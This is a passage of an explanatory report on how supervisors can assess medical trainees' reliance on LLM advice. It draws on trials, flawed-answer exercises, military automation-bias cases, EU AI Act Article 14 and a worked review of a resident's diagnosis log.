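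Feedback begins with the trainee's own account of what went wrong. The supervisor then asks Hill's question about where her reasoning diverged from the AI's and which was right. She had formed no opinion before she opened the LLM, so the two never diverged, and that is worth discussing. The supervisor also teaches her the signs of a torn aorta and explains that an LLM can't account for a finding that nobody entered.

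The recommendation covers what the trainee should do next time. Chang and Day (2025), in *Foundations of AI in Clinical Education*, ask whether she should keep using AI for such cases, how she should change the way she uses it, and whether she needs direct or indirect supervision. Her supervisor might let her keep using AI if she writes down her own diagnosis and both blood pressures before consulting it, and he might ask to see her next few chest pain patients himself.

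A trainee's account of her conversation with the AI may be inaccurate, as the pilots' memories of the false fire alert were, so her supervisor should look at the chat itself. But AAAAI's *Teaching Fellows About AI* (2026), a handout for allergy specialists, recommends "temporary chat" features to protect privacy, and these may leave no history for him to read. She could instead copy her prompt into a log after removing anything that identifies the patient. He also has to know that she used AI. Hill warns that when senior doctors don't show residents how they use AI, residents use it "badly — and privately".

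No trial of DEFT-AI seems to have been published. The original article is a review, and *From authoring to editing*, which builds on it to propose training in checking AI-written notes, calls it "recently proposed". The protocol's questions are sensible, but there is no evidence yet that asking them changes what residents do when the supervisor is absent. A trial could train some supervisors in the method, then test their residents on unsupervised cases with planted errors.

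### Dividing the work or interweaving it

The teaching step also covers two ways of working with AI. A "centaur" gives some parts of the task to the AI and keeps the critical decisions. A "cyborg" works with the AI throughout, repeatedly revising its output. Abdulnour and colleagues recommend the centaur approach for risky or uncertain tasks and the cyborg approach for well-defined, low-risk tasks.

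The resident would examine the patient with chest pain and make her own diagnosis, then ask the LLM which conditions make a blood thinner dangerous. She could write his discharge letter as a cyborg, passing drafts back and forth with the LLM. But dividing the work protects the patient only if she makes the diagnosis herself, rather than leaving it to the LLM and typing up the notes.

The centaur approach also makes the trainee easier to supervise, because her work stays separate from the AI's. If she and the AI instead revise a document together for twenty rounds, neither she nor her supervisor may be able to say which of them first proposed the diagnosis.

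### A human teacher with the machine's data

A trial at McGill University tested what a human teacher adds when an AI is already monitoring the learner. Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance*, randomly assigned 88 medical students to receive one of three kinds of feedback while removing a simulated brain tumour. An AI tutor assessed their movements every 0.2 seconds. It registered an error when a measure such as the force on an instrument stayed more than one standard deviation from the experts' benchmark for over a second.

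One group heard the AI tutor's voice. The second heard a neurosurgical resident read out the tutor's exact words. The third was taught by a resident who saw the same alerts but chose what to say. After six short practice operations, the students performed a longer, more realistic one without feedback. The AI scored it from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert).

| Source of feedback during practice | Students analysed | Average score on the realistic operation |
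|---|---|---|
| AI tutor's voice | 30 | −0.35 |
| Resident reading the AI tutor's words | 29 | −0.32 |
| Resident using the AI's data in their own words | 28 | −0.14 |

The third group scored significantly higher than the other two, though its lead over the second was only just significant (P = 0.049). It also had a lower risk of bleeding and tissue injury than the group taught by the AI alone. *Intelligent, Human-Centric Delivery Is Needed to Maximize AI*, a commentary by Pugh, Alikhani and Rodman, states that the second group also outperformed the first on the realistic operation, but the gap of 0.03 was not significant. A human voice alone made a significant difference only in the fifth practice operation.

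The benefit therefore seems to come from a teacher who interprets the data for a particular student. However, one resident taught the whole third group, and he may have been a better teacher than the two who taught the second. The trial also had no group whose teacher lacked the AI's data. In an earlier trial that Giglio and colleagues cite, students learned more from the AI tutor than from experts who could not see its data, which suggests the data helps teachers as well.

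The third group reported a higher intrinsic cognitive load, the mental effort that a task itself requires, than the AI-only group, by 0.56 points on a five-point scale. Giglio and colleagues had expected personal teaching to be less demanding. The third group also reported more emotions such as frustration and fear. These students still performed best, so the extra effort may have been part of how they learned, though it could be too much for a beginner operating on a real patient.

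The trial did not measure reliance, so the students' better scores don't show that they judged the AI's advice any better. The researchers planted no errors in the tutor's feedback, and students did not have to decide whether to accept or reject it. The trial also doesn't show whether the residents who taught would have noticed a false alert. It does support giving supervisors detailed data on a trainee's work and leaving them free to explain it.

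### Flawed answers and cases without AI

Supervisors can test a trainee's judgement directly with prepared cases. An editorial described in BMJ Group's *Overreliance on AI risks eroding new and future doctors’ critical thinking* recommends giving learners a mix of correct and deliberately flawed AI answers. Learners accept, amend or reject each answer and justify the decision from primary sources. This exercise brings the planned failures used in the Berlin experiments into the classroom, but the editorial is an opinion piece and reports no test of it.

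The option to amend is useful because many wrong answers are partly right. An LLM might suspect a torn aorta and recommend an urgent scan, but advise starting a blood thinner in the meantime. A resident who rejects the whole answer also rejects the good advice to scan. Requiring reasons also makes guessing easier to detect.

Students may become too suspicious if they know that the exercise contains errors. In *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful for evaluating AI*, Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025) asked 148 final-year students in London to judge ten exam answers from GPT-3.5, five of them wrong. On the median question, 61% judged the answer correctly, or 56% if they also had to give an accurate reason. Averaging the published results by question shows that 71% of students identified a wrong answer correctly, but only 57% did so for a right answer. The questions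 may have differed in difficulty, and by the end only about 60% of students were responding. Still, a teacher who scored only the five wrong answers would have missed that students misjudged right answers more often.

The study tested students once, so it can't show whether practice improves their judgement. The students mostly credited their pathology and case-based teaching with helping them, which fits the evidence that people need to know the subject to check an AI.

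A rise in confidence is a poor substitute for such a test. *Beyond the Black Box* (Stephenson, Daum and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-minute workshop that taught residents to question an LLM's answer, check it against trusted sources and decide whether it fits the patient. The share who felt confident appraising AI output rose from 60% before the workshop to 80% after it, but nobody tested whether they caught more errors. Deciding whether the answer fits the patient matters most in the chest pain case, because the LLM's advice would be right for a heart attack.

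Trainees also need assessment without AI. The BMJ editorial recommends supervised stations and in-person exams for skills such as physical examination and professional judgement. *The Real Risk*, a post from Virginia Tech Carilion, describes a similar check on note-writing in a US residency programme there. Residents write their own notes for six months and must then pass a review with a faculty mentor before they can use AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded conversations. The post questions whether six months is enough. Passing once also doesn't show that the skill will last, so the programme would need to repeat the review.

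An exam without AI measures skill, and planted errors measure what a trainee does with advice. A supervisor needs both results:

| Diagnoses similar cases without AI | Rejects planted errors | What the trainee probably needs |
|---|---|---|
| Well | Usually | Looser supervision for this kind of case |
| Well | Seldom | Practice comparing the AI's answer with her own |
| Poorly | Seldom | Teaching about the condition before more work with AI |
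| Poorly | Usually | A check on whether she also rejects correct advice |

### Who checks the supervisor?

Supervisors rely on AI too. Abdulnour told WBUR (2025) that OpenEvidence had changed his decisions and his team's, and that this was "happening every day". In the case he described, later tests showed that the AI had been right. The same broadcast cites an American Medical Association figure that two-thirds of physicians use AI in some capacity. Some supervisors also know less about the tools than their residents do, according to UCSF's *Latest Publications on AI in Medical Education* (2025).

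DEFT-AI doesn't assign anyone to question the supervisor. Chang and Day ask educators to consider how comfortable they are with AI and whether they need more training, but people judge their own reliance poorly. A department could instead include senior doctors in the exercises with flawed answers, and have a colleague ask them the DEFT-AI questions about a few of their own cases. Residents who watched would also see that the questions aren't a punishment for beginners.

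A supervisor who avoids AI can still absorb its answer from the resident's note. A study could measure this directly by giving senior doctors the same wrong notes and having half the doctors form their own diagnosis before reading them. For example, if supervisors caught 16 of 20 wrong LLM diagnoses when they assessed the patient first but only 8 when they read the note first, reading the note first would let 12 errors through instead of 4.

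Figures on how supervisors and institutions check a trainee's reliance on AI are hard to find. In the nearest comparison, Skitka's two-person crews did not do detectably better than people flying alone.

An independent check requires the supervisor to use separate evidence as well as form a separate opinion. If a resident's note leaves out a second blood pressure reading that points to a torn aorta, a supervisor who reads the note without seeing the diagnosis can still miss the tear. The supervisor needs to see the patient, or at least the original measurements.

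A supervisor could write his own diagnosis before opening the resident's. Doing this for every patient would take too long, so a department could reserve it for decisions where a mistake could kill the patient, plus a small random sample of the rest. The department could then compare how many errors the supervisor catches with and without that step.

### How the US Army and Navy supervised similar systems

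Armed forces have decades of experience with the same problem. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar, and both can fire without human action unless an operator stops them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how the two services used these systems.

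Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default mode for the Patriot missile system, because a ballistic missile leaves operators little time to decide. Critics described the training as "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them it misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents the system was only semi-automatic, and an operator confirmed the wrong target. One researcher concluded that a semi-automatic system with poorly trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system".

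The Navy left more to its crews. Several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be malfunctioning. Three years earlier, in 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* was already fighting Iranian ships when it shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending.

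Kahn and colleagues attribute the Patriot operators' excessive trust mainly to doctrine, training and the system's earlier success in the 1991 Gulf War. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also blamed Patriot's displays and software, along with its operating philosophy and protocols. In the case of the *Vincennes*, Kahn and colleagues emphasise the extreme stress on the crew, and do not blame a malfunction or a doctrine of trusting the machine.

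The comparison is suggestive at best. The two services faced different threats, and a few disasters can't show which approach is safer. The 1991 manual came three years after the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, so it isn't evidence of what that crew had learned. Because the crew misread correct information, it is unclear whether distrust of Aegis played any part.

Hospitals often treat a doctor's signature as proof that a person has checked the AI. The Patriot cases are a warning against this, because the operators also had to confirm the target. For the signature to be evidence of a real check, a hospital has to give the doctor time to disagree with the AI and practice in doing so.

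### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

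For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. It doesn't require this for medical AI, but a supervisor who reads a resident's AI-assisted note before forming their own judgment loses the chance to verify the case separately.

Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, the rules for the high-risk uses it lists apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A hospital should check the current consolidated text for the dates that apply before planning around them.

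Even when it applies, Article 14 will solve only part of the problem. It covers only high-risk systems, and a general-purpose LLM on a resident's phone may not count as one. Awareness that a system can fail is also not enough, since Skitka's students knew that their aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong instructions. A hospital has to look at its doctors' decisions to know whether they use their power to override.

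### Reviewing one resident's log

Suppose a resident has kept a log for three months. For each of 200 patients, she recorded her first diagnosis, the LLM's diagnosis and her final one, and her supervisor later added the outcome. Her first diagnosis matched the LLM's for 150 patients. For the other 50, she switched to the LLM's diagnosis in 20 cases and kept her own in 30. Her final diagnosis therefore matched the LLM's for 170 of the 200 patients, an acceptance rate of 85%.

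The supervisor has time to discuss 24 cases. Stephenson and colleagues advise matching scrutiny to clinical risk, so he starts with the 12 disagreements in which a mistake could have killed or disabled the patient. He adds six at random from the other 38 disagreements and six from the 150 agreements.

The supervisor needs to review cases where the trainee and the LLM agreed, because both may have made the same mistake. But if that happened in five cases, a random sample of six has only about a 19% chance of including any of them. The supervisor should therefore also look up any patient who returned unexpectedly or got worse, including those the trainee treated without consulting the LLM.

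Five of the cases might look like this:

| Patient's problem | Her first diagnosis | LLM's diagnosis | Her final diagnosis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden back pain | Kidney stone | Torn aorta | Kidney stone | Torn aorta |
| Swollen calf | Blood clot | Muscle strain | Blood clot | Blood clot |
| Breathlessness | Heart failure | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Heart failure |
| Stomach pain | Stomach infection | Appendicitis | Appendicitis | Appendicitis |
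| Fever and headache | Flu | Flu | Flu | Meningitis |

The supervisor should first discuss the trainee's override in the back pain case, because she rejected correct advice about a condition that can kill within hours. He should ask why she was so sure the patient had a kidney stone, and whether she considered calling him when the LLM disagreed.

When a trainee correctly overrides an LLM's answer about a patient's swollen calf, her supervisor should still ask why. If she knew about the patient's recent long flight and hadn't told the LLM, she had a good reason that she can use again. If the answer merely "felt wrong", she may have been lucky. The supervisor can skip overrides that changed only the wording of a letter.

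If the supervisor reviewed only the trainee's overrides, he would miss the other three patients. She gave up a correct diagnosis for the breathless patient, and he needs to know what persuaded her. For the patient with stomach pain, he can ask which finding convinced her that the LLM was right. After the meningitis case, which RAIR and RSR leave out, she needs teaching about headaches with fever.

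He shouldn't calculate an error rate from these 24 cases for her appraisal. He chose many of them because they were dangerous disagreements, so mistakes are probably more common among them than in the whole log.

If the hospital had set a target acceptance rate of 90%, she would have had to accept the LLM's answer for ten more patients. Among her 30 overrides, she was right 18 times and the LLM was right 12 times. The same 90% rate could therefore mean ten more patients with the right diagnosis, if the extra acceptances all came from the 12 cases where the LLM was right, or ten more with the wrong one, if they all came from the 18 where she was.

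The target doesn't help her tell these cases apart, and it rewards her for deferring to the LLM whenever she is unsure. A minimum override rate would be no better, because she could meet it by rejecting harmless advice. Either figure would go out of date whenever the hospital changed its LLM. If the new model made half as many errors, a careful resident should override it less often, and a supervisor who held her to the old rate would be asking her to reject good advice.
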